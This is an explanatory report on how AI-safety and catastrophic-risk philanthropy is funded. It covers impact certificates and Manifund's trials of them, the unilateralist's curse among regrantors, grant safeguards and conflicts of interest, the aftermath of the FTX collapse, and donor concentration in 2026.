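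Reserving profits for charity weakens the objection. Farah can't spend her profits on herself, but she, not the funder, chooses which causes they go to. This could be an improvement if she is a better judge, but a loss if she was only quick. An ordinary grant is cheaper for projects that everyone recognises as good. Certificates make more sense for projects the funder would have missed or turned down.

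### Prizes never fall below zero

An impact certificate is worth the same whether the project causes a disaster or does nothing. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, argue that investors will therefore pay for projects that everyone expects to do more harm than good. Alexander illustrates this with a malaria cure that costs $1 million and produces $5 million of benefit, but has a 25 percent chance of also causing cancers that do $100 million of harm.

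| Outcome | Probability | Value to the world | Prize for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure works safely | 75% | +$5M | $5M |
| Cure causes cancer | 25% | –$95M | $0 |
| Average | | –$20M | $3.75M |

After paying the $1 million, investors expect a profit of $2.75 million from a project that makes the world $20 million worse off on average.

Betting against a harmful project's certificate doesn't correct its price. If the project has a 10 percent chance of a $1 million prize, its certificate is worth $100,000, and anyone who bets that it is worth less loses money on average. It also isn't enough for most funders to be careful, because the price depends on the most generous buyer.

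Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about catastrophic risks, where a project can often either help or do great damage. An experiment meant to prevent a pandemic can release a virus, and a list of dangerous experiments can inspire someone to try one. Projects that only a certificate market would fund are also more likely to be harmful, since other funders may have seen the danger and refused.

Denis Drescher, who was building a certificate marketplace with two colleagues, had already proposed that funders pay no more than a project seemed worth before it began. Under this rule, the malaria cure would earn nothing, even if it worked. But a funder who knows that nobody was hurt will tend to underestimate how dangerous the project was. The rule also requires funders to forecast a project's value, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary, although Alexander thought spotting possible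 harm might be easier than predicting success.

Another proposal was to make participants put down a deposit, which the funder would destroy if the project did harm. For the malaria cure, the deposit would have to be more than $11 million, eleven times the cost of the project, before investors expected to lose money. Few people could afford that, and it would deter many good projects. Compulsory insurance would spread the cost and make insurers estimate the danger, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

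Drescher's team promised to remove dangerous projects from its site and said it could shut the site down at any time. These safeguards work only if the people in charge recognise the danger. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt added that anyone who hopes to be paid later for creating a successful market has a reason to play down its risks, so they wanted donors to fund the work of creating these markets only in advance.

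One commenter thought the critics were holding certificates to an unfair standard, because start-up investors can't lose more than they put in either. Someone replied that start-ups usually grow if they do well and stop if they do badly, and that people they harm can sue. A single experiment or publication can do lasting damage before anyone stops the project or sues. This seems right for the most dangerous projects, but it is a weak reason to oppose certificates for, say, a forecasting website. Reserving profits for charity should also discourage investors who care only about money, though well-meaning ones can still be too optimistic.

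### Results that are hard to see

If a pandemic doesn't happen, nobody can point to the grant that prevented it. Replying to commenters, Ofer gave the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples where it is still unclear, even in hindsight, whether the effect on catastrophic risk was good or bad.

Funders can pay for something easier to observe. Alexander considered fixed prices, such as $1,000 for every life saved, and rough ones, such as $500,000 for an important insight into AI alignment and $100,000 for a minor one. Fixed prices encourage founders to do the least that qualifies. If a funder pays $500 for every person taught to reason better, a founder earns the most by teaching many people very little. Rough prices reduce this problem, but founders must again guess how the funder will judge their work.

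Waiting a year removes some uncertainty. After an AI safety conference, a funder knows that the team managed to run it, that people came, and that they liked it, but not whether any of them will do work that makes AI safer. After a research project, the funder can read the paper but usually still has to guess whether it matters. So certificates can relieve the funder of the risk that nothing gets done, which is substantial with untested people, but the funder still has to do much of the forecasting that makes this field difficult.

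### A prize that might not come

A funder can lose interest or run out of money while the project is under way. Alexander imagined a new chief executive at Open Philanthropy who approved only two thirds as many projects. If the cut affected all projects equally, Farah's $10,000 share would be worth about $6,700, even though the laboratory study had not changed. If the funder left the field, the share would be worth nothing. In July 2022 Alexander named the FTX Future Fund as one of the large donors that might back a market, but it shut down four months later.

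Optimism set aside 859 million of its OP tokens for retroactive rewards. Its *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* later proposed at most 5 million for one season, down from 16 million the season before, partly because the programme still had to demonstrate its long-term effectiveness. *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* reports that Optimism then paused the programme, after committing 81.4 million tokens, or 9.5 percent of the amount set aside. The rest remains reserved for future rewards, so Optimism didn't break a promise to any particular project, but developers who had been working in the hope of a reward in the next round had no way to collect one.

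Several independent funders would help investors, who could sell to another funder if one left. It would also stop a single buyer from playing investors off against each other. To prevent the same problem, Buterin suggested that a funder announce a valuation and buy any share offered at that price while the valuation stands. Neither remedy would help investors much if no funder wants to take part.

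### Buying shares in companies instead

In 2026 Austin Chen offered to lead a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano, Alexander and Habryka, but nobody signed up. Manifund still considers such markets the best of the known ways to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but it decided after small trials that certificates weren't worth the complication at that size. It now suggests that many founders start an ordinary company or a public-benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

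A small fund can buy shares in a company when it starts. If the company's work goes well, a large donor can award it a prize, buy its services, or invest at a higher valuation and let the early backers sell. For example, a fund that pays $100,000 for a tenth of a company values it at $1 million. If a large donor later buys the fund's shares at a valuation of $3 million, the fund gets $300,000. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made this kind of early investment in Equistamp and Seldon.

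Courts and investors already know how company shares work, so nobody has to invent rules about ownership or founders' pay. A company can also earn money from customers, so its backers depend less on a donor keeping a promise. But customers may want something other than lower catastrophic risk, and a founder who needs revenue will be tempted to provide it. A share covers everything the company does, while a certificate can cover one study. If a donor awards the company a prize, its managers can spend it on new work instead of passing it on to shareholders.

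The theoretical objections mostly still apply. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they too can profit from gambles that might hurt everyone else. A large donor that pays the full value of the work still keeps no surplus and still has to decide what the work was worth. The surplus may be a bigger problem here, because shareholders who invest their own money can keep the profits. Alexander had already wondered how the authorities would react if a tax-exempt charity sent large sums to venture capitalists.

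Many of the field's established organisations, including METR, MATS and Lightcone, are charities and have no shares to sell. To accommodate them, Manifund is starting with demonstration impact markets that use pretend money. It also plans to publish its own calculations of impact, which might at first compare funds such as Longview and Lightcone Commons instead of the charities they support. It hopes to convince donors that these calculations are better than anyone else's.

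## What the trials of impact certificates found

In March 2023 Scott Alexander and Manifold Markets tested impact certificates with real money. They promised at least $20,000 in prizes for projects related to forecasting, and Alexander warned investors that he would spend no more than $40,000. Only accredited investors could take part, and they could keep any profit. The investors put $33,220 into 18 projects.

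Six months later five judges, including Alexander and Austin Chen, estimated what each project had been worth. Alexander announced on Astral Codex Ten that he would buy the certificates at the median estimate. At that price investors would have lost money on 17 of the 18 projects. He and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, at a cost of $10,000, and both became profitable. These are the results for four of the projects the judges liked best:

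| Project | Valuation when sold | Final valuation | Investors' return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops on reasoning and effective altruism at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 | $25.00 |
| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for college students | about $5,000 | $9,200 | $1.84 |
| Manifolio, which calculates how much to bet on Manifold | about $5,300 | $9,200 | $1.73 |
| A study of how well people forecast long-term effects | about $3,000 | $2,000 | $0.67 |

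The other 14 projects came to about $3,200 in total.

Alexander compared the $33,220 that investors had spent with the projects' final value of $31,125. Investors did worse than this comparison suggests, because founders had kept some of the shares. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio received about $4,300 between them, so investors got back at most $26,800, or 81 cents on the dollar. Investors had also valued the 18 projects at a total of $45,000. Since Alexander's spending limit was $40,000, they would have lost money on average even if every project had gone perfectly.

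### What the judges could and couldn't see

Max Morawski expected about ten students at his Maryland workshops and got 60. Alexander estimated the value of the workshops. If Morawski taught for three years and 5 percent of his students became committed to these ideas, that would be nine people, about half of whom would have found the movement anyway. Of the other four, one might give away a tenth of a lifetime's income and another might have a useful career. Alexander guessed that each of those two would do $100,000 worth of good, and put the total at $100,000, although his figures add up to $200,000.

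He didn't trust the answer, because this kind of reasoning makes teaching look better than every other kind of grant. Forecasting was also a small part of the classes. Most judges chose amounts between $5,000 and $10,000. Morawski had sold his whole certificate for $300, so his investor received all $7,500, and Alexander invited Morawski to ask for some of his other expenses back.

A reader objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a panel of rationalists had declared the teaching of rationalism a great success before seeing what the students did. Alexander partly agreed. He had wanted a quick test, and he compared the sale to an early investor selling shares in a start-up that is still growing.

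The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's project, an impact market for investigative journalism in India. He was building it with hypercerts, which are impact certificates recorded on a blockchain. Four judges recommended fairly small amounts. The fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined, because he thought the project had perhaps a 5 to 10 percent chance of being worth over $1 million. Chen thought $50,000 was crazy for some design mock-ups and code, but admitted that a 5 percent chance of $1 million sounded fairly reasonable.

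Mehta's certificate was valued at the median, $1,000, rather than the average, which would have been at least $10,000. Alexander felt that he had failed Mehta, because certificates were supposed to free funders from predicting the future and this project wasn't finished. He let Mehta and his main investor choose between taking $1,000 immediately and selling later, for up to $10,000 if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed. Waiting made sense only if they thought success was at least 10 percent likely.

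### Whether investors chose well

The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise betting on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. The project went as planned, but the judges couldn't see what it added to the many markets already there. Chen pointed out that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the money, so the project's funding is weak evidence of how well independent investors judge projects.

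Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a site that presents prediction markets in the style of a newspaper. Its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000. Investors were right to refuse his price, but an ordinary grantmaker could have paid his costs.

One reader suggested that judges publish a short first impression of each project before the sale, which might have saved the $8,000. Alexander replied that his previous main grant round had received 500 applications, and that writing something about each would take longer than judging them the usual way. Investors in certificates need to know what the funder wants, but explaining it takes up the time that certificates are supposed to save.

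Alexander rated the trial four out of ten and Chen gave it six. Both were pleased that the basic procedure had worked, from sale to payment. Chen took the results as some evidence that, for very new projects, one organisation that selects carefully may do better than a competitive market. He thought the rule about accredited investors might have kept out people with good judgement.

Alexander noted that investors profited on about 16 percent of the projects, compared with 35 percent in venture capital. Eighteen projects are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that gap. Even at venture capital's success rate, investors would profit on three or fewer of 18 projects about 8 percent of the time. Before Alexander and Chen raised their offers, investors had profited on only one. That would happen less than 1 percent of the time at the venture capital rate, so investors probably overpaid. Alexander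 didn't have the same $33,220 to spend on ordinary grants, so the trial can't show whether he would have chosen better projects.

### Essay contests and community projects

Manifund also tried certificates for essay contests. In spring 2023, people who entered Open Philanthropy's contest on AI could sell a share of any prize they might win. *Manifund*, an archive of passages from Alexander's blog, includes his example of a writer who thinks the chance of winning the $50,000 first prize is 10 percent. The writer could sell the prize rights for $7,500 to someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent, and both would expect to gain. The round's page on Manifund lists twelve entries, none of which won. A later contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk offered $6,000 in prizes and attracted nine entries but no investors.

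From November 2023 to February 2024, the Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects that were useful to Manifold's users. Manifund used the fund to test three changes to the system:

- Evaluators made offers every month instead of once at the end. Manifund thought the evaluators' comments gave founders useful feedback, but nobody accepted an early offer, because it covered only the work done so far. The evaluators gradually lost interest, and the last evaluation came a month late.
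- Software offered to buy or sell shares at any time, so that traders didn't have to find one another. Prices stayed too high, partly because people who didn't already own shares had no way to bet against a project.
- Founders set their own price instead of holding an auction. This was meant to be simpler, but it seemed to confuse people more.

The best projects had raised no money from investors, and Manifund concluded that an ordinary prize would have worked just as well. The Base Rate Times supports the same conclusion. But in both cases the founders could afford to work before being paid, and certificates are mainly for people who can't.

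Manifund nevertheless rated its 2023 work on certificates seven out of ten and described it as "working as intended, but not yet hitting product/market fit".

### The 2024 market for applications without a grant

Alexander used certificates on a larger scale in the 2024 round of ACX Grants, the grant programme he runs through his blog. He gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, and most of the other applicants could try to raise money on an impact market. This time anyone could invest, but investors could only give their proceeds to charity. Alexander expected AI safety projects to end up on the market more often than others, because he found them hard to judge and had possible conflicts of interest.

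About 140 applicants qualified and expressed interest, but many never completed the paperwork, and the market listed 53 proposals. Twelve raised the minimum they needed. Together they raised about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000, so investors bought roughly a quarter of the certificates by value. The average funded project raised about $4,200, compared with $41,000 for the average direct grant.

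In *Run a public online Turing Test with a variety of models*, Cameron Jones sought $5,000, enough for about 16,000 rounds of a game in which players talk for five minutes with a person or an AI system and guess which it is. He raised $1,999 at a valuation of $4,000. Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* lists other successful projects, including a group that sues over cruelty to farmed chickens, a hybrid car converted to chip wood, and the first year of AI Safety Tokyo.

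Investors showed little interest at first, so Manifund gave 24 people $500 each to invest, using a donation from Anton Makiievskyi. He then gave one of them another $5,000 because his comments were so thoughtful. These "micro-regrantors" directed about $17,000, a third of all the money in the market. Most of the 17 who answered a survey enjoyed taking part, and founders seemed to like discussing their projects with them. But some micro-regrantors found the valuations and auctions extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being asked to look for profits. The programme worked better as a small version of regranting than as a test of whether investors would risk their own money.

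The projects on the market were also the ones left over after Alexander had chosen his favourites. If they turn out worse than the 33 direct grants, that won't show that investors choose badly, because the most obviously good projects were already funded. However, not all the remaining projects were weak. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), Alexander wrote that he had usually turned projects down for lack of money, and had left some as test cases for the market.

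The projects Alexander had passed over could still answer a narrower question, which is whether investors can spot good projects that he missed. In a discussion of Manifund's announcement, a micro-regrantor argued that investors who made money on these projects would have outperformed Alexander by his own standards. Finding such projects is the main thing certificates are supposed to achieve, and the 2024 market was a reasonable way to test it. But the test has no result until a retroactive funder decides what the projects were worth.

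### Have the retroactive funders paid?

Manifund named five possible buyers: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Alexander's next grant round, the Long-Term Future Fund, and two similar funds, one for animal welfare and one for building up the effective altruism movement. Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* had particularly sought donors from biology, social science and other fields outside effective altruism's usual areas, but Alexander's programme was the only such donor it attracted.

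The funders' commitment was also vague. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* said only that the funders had "expressed interest". Manifund later wrote that they had agreed to take part and would award prizes in 2025.

Alexander proposed that funders pay what they would have granted in advance, divided by the chance of success they would have seen then. If the Long-Term Future Fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50 percent chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 for the certificate if the conference went well. Commenters noticed that Manifund's guide described a different rule, in which a funder pays the full value of the result. One suspected that there was no real mechanism, that funders would do whatever they felt like, and that some investors would feel misled.

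Alexander himself soon doubted the promise to judge certificates by the same standards as new applications. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he called it "meaningless/underspecified", because finished projects have a track record that can't be ignored. He considered either asking his evaluators what the results were worth or tricking them into thinking that each project was a new proposal. The second option was closer to the original promise, but he couldn't see how to do it.

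Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 new grants but said that the impact certificates had not been dealt with yet. No later announcement of a payout from any of the five funders has turned up, although one of their grant databases could list a payment that has gone unnoticed. Manifold's prediction market *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*, which was supposed to settle once the major funds had decided, was still open in September 2025.

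Almost two years after the sale, one investor's public account on Manifund showed $350 invested in two of the certificates and a balance of $150. These add up to exactly the $500 a micro-regrantor started with, which suggests that neither certificate had paid anything by then. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the five possible buyers, has since closed.

### Manifund's verdict

By spring 2024, Manifund was less excited about certificates. It had struggled to interest investors and hadn't found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. Another problem was the wait after the first sale in 2023. Manifund's founders had little to do for six months while the projects were under way, and they took up regranting in the meantime.

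In 2026 Manifund concluded that its plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out". Few people can judge a new charity the way a good early investor judges a start-up, and coordinating everyone costs too much when the sums are small. For example, if an investor's time is worth $100 an hour, eight hours of research costs $800, nearly a fifth of what the average project raised on the 2024 market. For a project that needs $1 million, the same research costs less than a thousandth of the total. Larger projects take longer to assess, but probably not 200 times longer.

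Manifund still favours using certificates at scale because markets already coordinate huge sums and many people in the technology industry, and it doubts that central planners could do this equally well. It expects much more money to go to AI safety, and thinks language models could lower the cost of pricing unusual projects.

Optimism's much larger rounds can't show whether Manifund is right, because no investors had bought shares in the projects and tried to predict how voters would judge them.

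More money would make it worthwhile for investors to do research and could attract several independent buyers, but it would not make those buyers keep vague promises. Buying all twelve certificates from 2024 at their original valuations would cost about $200,000, roughly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average grant in 2025. Judging those projects and paying for the good ones would be a cheap way to persuade investors that buyers will pay in the next market.

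## Safeguards against harmful projects, conflicts of interest and donor failure

Regranting, speculation grants and the S-process all let one enthusiastic person fund a project even if most people would refuse to. This helps good projects that others underrate, but also harmful ones.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone. The action happens if the person with the highest opinion of it goes ahead, and that opinion is usually too high. The problem gets worse as the number of people grows, even if none of them is selfish or biased. The paper gives the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many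 other people could have done the same but hadn't, and the rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

For grants, the arithmetic is short. If each of n funders independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, they all turn it down with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that somebody funds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Manifund had 13 regrantors in 2025. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of misjudging a particular harmful project, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single funder with the same judgement. With 40 speculators, roughly the number at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the chance would be 87 percent.

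The 5 percent is only an illustration. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a model in which each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, each person has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the project is good. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent.

The formula assumes that every funder considers the project, can pay for all of it, and makes mistakes independently. A regrantor who never hears about a project can't fund it, although a rejected applicant can keep asking. A harmful project is also less likely to be funded if it costs more than one regrantor can afford. If it needs two backers out of 13, its chance of being funded is about 14 percent instead of 49.

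Regrantors' mistakes aren't independent either, because they read the same arguments and rely on one another's assessments. If the 13 regrantors made only four independent assessments between them, the 49 percent would fall to about 19 percent. Some projects are also more deceptive than others. If one harmful project in ten fooled each regrantor half the time and the other nine never fooled anyone, each regrantor would still have an average error rate of 5 percent, but the group would fund only about 10 percent of harmful projects. The deceptive ones would almost always find funding, though, usually from several regrantors, so a second opinion would give little protection against them.

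### What a stricter rule would block

The same arithmetic applies to good projects. The table below assumes that each funder would independently back a good project 30 percent of the time, a good but strange one 10 percent of the time, and a harmful one 5 percent of the time.

| Project | One funder decides | Any one of 13 | Any two of 13 | Majority of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 99% | 94% | 6% |
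| Good but strange | 10% | 75% | 38% | about 0% |
| Harmful | 5% | 49% | 14% | about 0% |

A majority vote would stop almost all projects, harmful or not. Requiring a second backer prevents most harmful grants and blocks few ordinary good projects, but it halves the number of unusual good ones that get funded. Vetoes have the opposite problem to unilateral grants. If any of 13 people can veto a good project and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly disliking it, the chance that someone blocks it is again 49 percent.

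A comment on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* makes the point that the bad grants made by many separate funders must be weighed against the good grants that a central funder misses, and that it isn't obvious which matter more. If ten good but strange projects apply for every harmful one, replacing a single funder with 13 independent ones adds about 6.5 good grants for every 0.44 harmful ones. The change does more good than harm unless a harmful project does about 15 times as much damage as a good project does good. Chen's intuition is that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. He may be right about blogs, software and most research, but the harm from a grant that contributes to a pandemic could outweigh the good from all the good ones.

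History doesn't clearly support caution. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that they don't need a further rule. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have helped humanity overall, though they suspect that people remember its successes better than its failures. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but claims that the dangers there are already widely understood. A part-time regrantor with five hours a month may not understand them.

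Regrantors can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without giving anyone a veto. One method is to set a higher bar for a project when more people could fund it. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lone funder should act on any positive estimate of a project's value, but each of two funders should require an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and each of four should require a full standard deviation. Another method is to defer to the other possible funders, even when the regrantor thinks they are wrong, and fund a project only if most of them would probably approve.

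Both methods work better if regrantors know which funders have already rejected a project. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund met donors who had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would have supported them, when it had already rejected some of them. The fund often couldn't publish its reasons, since they might involve private information or rumours about an applicant. Nanda evidently had this problem in mind when he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by Asterisk. He wrote in his Manifund comment that existing funders had missed the fellowship, so he wasn't funding something they had rejected for good reason.

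### When the proposal itself is dangerous

A biosecurity proposal can do harm before anyone funds it, because explaining why a defence is necessary may require describing a weakness that an attacker could use. One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is gene drives, which are genetic changes that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit. Gene drives might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but they might also let someone sabotage an ecosystem. A single person can release the organism or publish the method.

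Manifund's public pages are poorly suited to projects whose details could be dangerous to publish. In 2023 Chen wrote that ideally almost no information would be private, with a possible exception for things like how to build bombs. Manifund suggests that applicants go to other funders if their projects aren't suitable for publication, but this relies on applicants to recognise the danger. Manifund's staff review a grant before the recipient withdraws the money and can still stop the payment, but by then the proposal may have been online for weeks and people may have read it.

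Lightcone Commons keeps applications off the public web, and Habryka speaks to new donors first to make sure they will treat applicants' information carefully. Evaluators can restrict who sees their comments. But every participating donor can read every application, and the chance that a donor will be careless rises as the platform grows.

Asking colleagues for advice spreads the information further, even though it is normally the obvious remedy for the curse. Scientific journals faced the same problem in the early 2000s, after publishing two studies that some people thought could help developers of biological weapons. A group of journals agreed to screen papers for material that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on those papers. A funding platform could similarly have one biosecurity specialist read sensitive applications before anyone else does. Manifund had only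 one regrantor focused on biosecurity in 2023, so it would probably have to find a specialist elsewhere.

### What the platforms check before paying

| Platform | What it checks | Who can stop a grant |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | Downside risk, conflicts of interest, charitable purpose | Staff |
| Manifund | Legality, public benefit, fit with its mission | Staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators' assessments, then legal and background checks | The donor, or staff if a check fails |
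| Lightcone Commons | Basic checks against fraud, then final due diligence | Each donor for their own money; Lightcone if it handles the payment |

The FTX Future Fund told its regrantors that staff would screen their recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and legal problems. Harm is the most important of these and the hardest to check, because a dangerous project can be legal, charitable and well-intentioned.

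Manifund's formal checks are mostly legal. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* describes an agreement in which recipients promise not to support political candidates, encourage people to break the law or use the grant for improper private gain. In almost all cases they also promise not to lobby. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but expects to defer to its regrantors often. This deference makes the programme fast, but it also means the regrantor is usually the only person who has thought hard about whether the project could backfire.

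At SFF, an evaluator who thinks a project is dangerous can argue against it before the money goes out, but can't reduce what a colleague allocates. Tallinn can change the final grant, so the warning is useful if it reaches him. Habryka doesn't let donors and evaluators on Lightcone Commons block one another's grants, because he wants people who strongly disagree to use the same platform. Lightcone can refuse to process a payment, but the donor can then send the money directly.

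Having several funders with different rules also makes it easier to get around any one funder's rules. Manifund usually avoids giving budgets to professional grantmakers, but it made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy, partly because he could then make grants that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. This second budget is useful if Longview is reluctant because of its reputation, but it removes a safeguard if Longview is worried that a grant could cause harm.

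### Conflicts of interest in a small field

When Becker had a conflict of interest with the people behind a pandemic project, he passed the project to Kleinwaks, who made her own decision. Manifund doesn't require this. Regrantors may sometimes fund projects they advise or are otherwise involved in, subject to a stricter review, but they generally can't pay their own salaries.

Manifund relies heavily on disclosure. Lauren Mangla, who gave Lightcone $50,000, said in her public comment that her employer, the AI Futures Project, had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Thomas Larsen added a conflict-of-interest note to his $10,000 contribution. Manifund also lists a $19,000 grant from Nanda for "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", a title that suggests he was supervising the research. Disclosure lets later donors give an endorsement less weight, but the first donor has usually already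 given the money by then.

Rachel Weinberg, who helped build Manifund's site, agreed with critics that her $50,000 regranting budget looked bad, and said she had at first told Chen she didn't want the money. But she thought using the site as a regrantor had made her better at building it. In the comments on Manifund's announcement, critics replied that a budget of $5,000 or $10,000 might have been enough for that. Chen disagreed because $10,000 might pay for only a single grant. Manifund had told its main donor about the budget in advance, and one commenter thought the donor was the person with standing to object. That is a fair point about the donor's money, but applicants also have an interest in who gets a budget.

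The institutions, like the people, have ties to one another. SFF has helped pay for Manifund's regrantors, and Manifund has lent money to Lightcone and to a firm belonging to one of its own regrantors. Habryka helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform he runs and where he is also an evaluator. The platform's standard 3 percent fee on that amount would be about $60,000.

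Because of these connections, an applicant who falls out with a few people may have trouble at several supposedly independent funders, and people who depend on these funders may hesitate to criticise them. The connections don't show that anyone made a grant for a bad reason.

The usual defence of allowing conflicts of interest is that the people who can tell whether an unusual piece of AI safety research is any good have often taught, hired or worked with its author. If they all had to recuse themselves, people who knew less would decide. This justifies consulting them, but not letting them decide alone. If a committee of twelve averages its scores and one member adds six points for a friend, the average rises by only half a point. A regrantor can simply pay the friend, and an S-process evaluator with enough budget can do almost the same. Becker's solution used his knowledge of the project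 without leaving him in control of the money, and it required only another regrantor with time to assess the project.

### What happened to FTX's grants

FTX and its sister trading firm Alameda filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 after misusing customers' money. Fortune (2024) reports that their founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving 25 years in prison for the fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned that week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. More than 100 regrantors lost their budgets at the same time because, although they made decisions separately, all their money came from the same donor.

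People who had already received their grants could be asked to return the money. A bankruptcy estate collects a failed company's assets to repay its creditors. It can also try to reclaim payments the company made before it failed, even from recipients who knew nothing about the fraud and have already spent the money.

Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, repaid everything it had received in 2022 from FTX and its foundation. *EV updates* gives the total as $26,786,503, split between the charity's American and British branches. Habryka put the American branch's share at $22.5 million and guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering it (*Habryka's Quick takes*). Effective Ventures said only that the money had come from FTX or from a donor who agreed to this use, and that new donations wouldn't go towards the settlement. It also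 decided to split its projects into separate organisations, partly because the crisis had made the drawbacks of a shared legal structure much clearer. BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money.

Lightcone couldn't do the same. It had received about $5 million in 2022, and Habryka says it had spent or committed the money by the time the fraud became clear. By early 2023 Lightcone had run out of money. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for funds to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing debts. Habryka also left some of the estate's messages unanswered because every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait. He later came to think this advice was a mistake. The estate eventually sued.

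Habryka thinks bankruptcy law is too hard on charities. American law protects some gifts made by individuals, and he would like the protection to cover gifts from companies and foundations too. Someone replied to him that the protection doesn't apply when a donor meant to defraud creditors, so the change wouldn't have helped Lightcone. They also pointed out that a charity at least gets some work done with the money, while the victims get nothing. That is a strong reason to return whatever is left, but a group that has spent its grant on salaries may be able to repay it only by closing or by asking other donors to pay.

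FTX's customers did better than many people had feared. In October 2024, a court approved repaying them the full dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy, though that money now bought only a fraction of the cryptocurrency they had held. McGrath (2025) reports in *Defunct crypto exchange FTX begins to repay customers* that the first payments went out the following February.

Small grants turned out to be fairly safe from such claims. The 110 regrants of less than $50,000 that the Future Fund had reported by June 2022 averaged about $18,000. One commentator on the case estimated that the estate's senior lawyers charged about $2,000 an hour, so a grant of that size would have paid for about nine hours of their time. The estate's deadline for filing claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, except for claims against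 recipients who had already been sued or had agreed to an extension. A recipient in New Zealand noted that the limit there might be six years. Another recipient waited for the deadline and then gave the whole grant to GiveWell's top charities fund and GiveDirectly.

### How few donors there are in 2026

Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied all the money for SFF's main round in 2026 and are two of the biggest donors to Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving, which relies mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, accounts for more than half of this year's giving by the field's funders, according to a forecast in Manifund's bulletin. If Coefficient rejects a project, the applicant can still try SFF and Lightcone Commons, where other people will judge it, but some of the money there also comes from Moskovitz.

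In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) proposes testing an organisation's dependence by asking whether another funder could take over most of its budget if its main funder left. He thinks the answer is often no for Coefficient's grantees, and he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He wants the new money from AI companies to create several more large funders. Lewars runs an advisory firm and a small fund that could benefit from this, and he tells readers to discount his advice accordingly.

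He takes the unilateralist's curse seriously but thinks there would be too few large funders, under fifteen, for it to be a major problem. But even with fourteen funders, if each independently has a 5 percent chance of misjudging a harmful project, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one will fund it. His better argument is that large professional funders can share their assessments, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

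New donors also diversify the field's finances less than one might expect from their number. Much of the expected money consists of Anthropic shares, the OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI, and Tallinn is reportedly one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. A fall in the value of AI companies could therefore reduce many budgets at once. Habryka has promised to look for a replacement if a donor on Lightcone Commons fails to pay for an approved grant, but after a crash the other donors might be short of money too.

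## How the money divides among AI, biosecurity and other risks

Most of the money from these few donors goes to work on AI risk. In SFF's 2025 round, about 86 percent went to organisations working on AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. Manifund's regrantors spent at least 83 percent of their 2025 money on AI and made no grants solely for biosecurity. Neither programme funded a group whose main work is preventing nuclear war. We found no comparable breakdown for SFF's main round of 2026 or the first round of Lightcone Commons.

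### The Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025

The SFF percentages come from an outside tally that assigned each recipient to one or two areas based on its work over the previous two years. The low figure for an area counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The high figure adds the full grant to every other organisation that does some work on it. The percentages use the midpoint of the two figures.

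| Area | Low | High | Midpoint | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2M | $30.6M | $29.4M | 86% |
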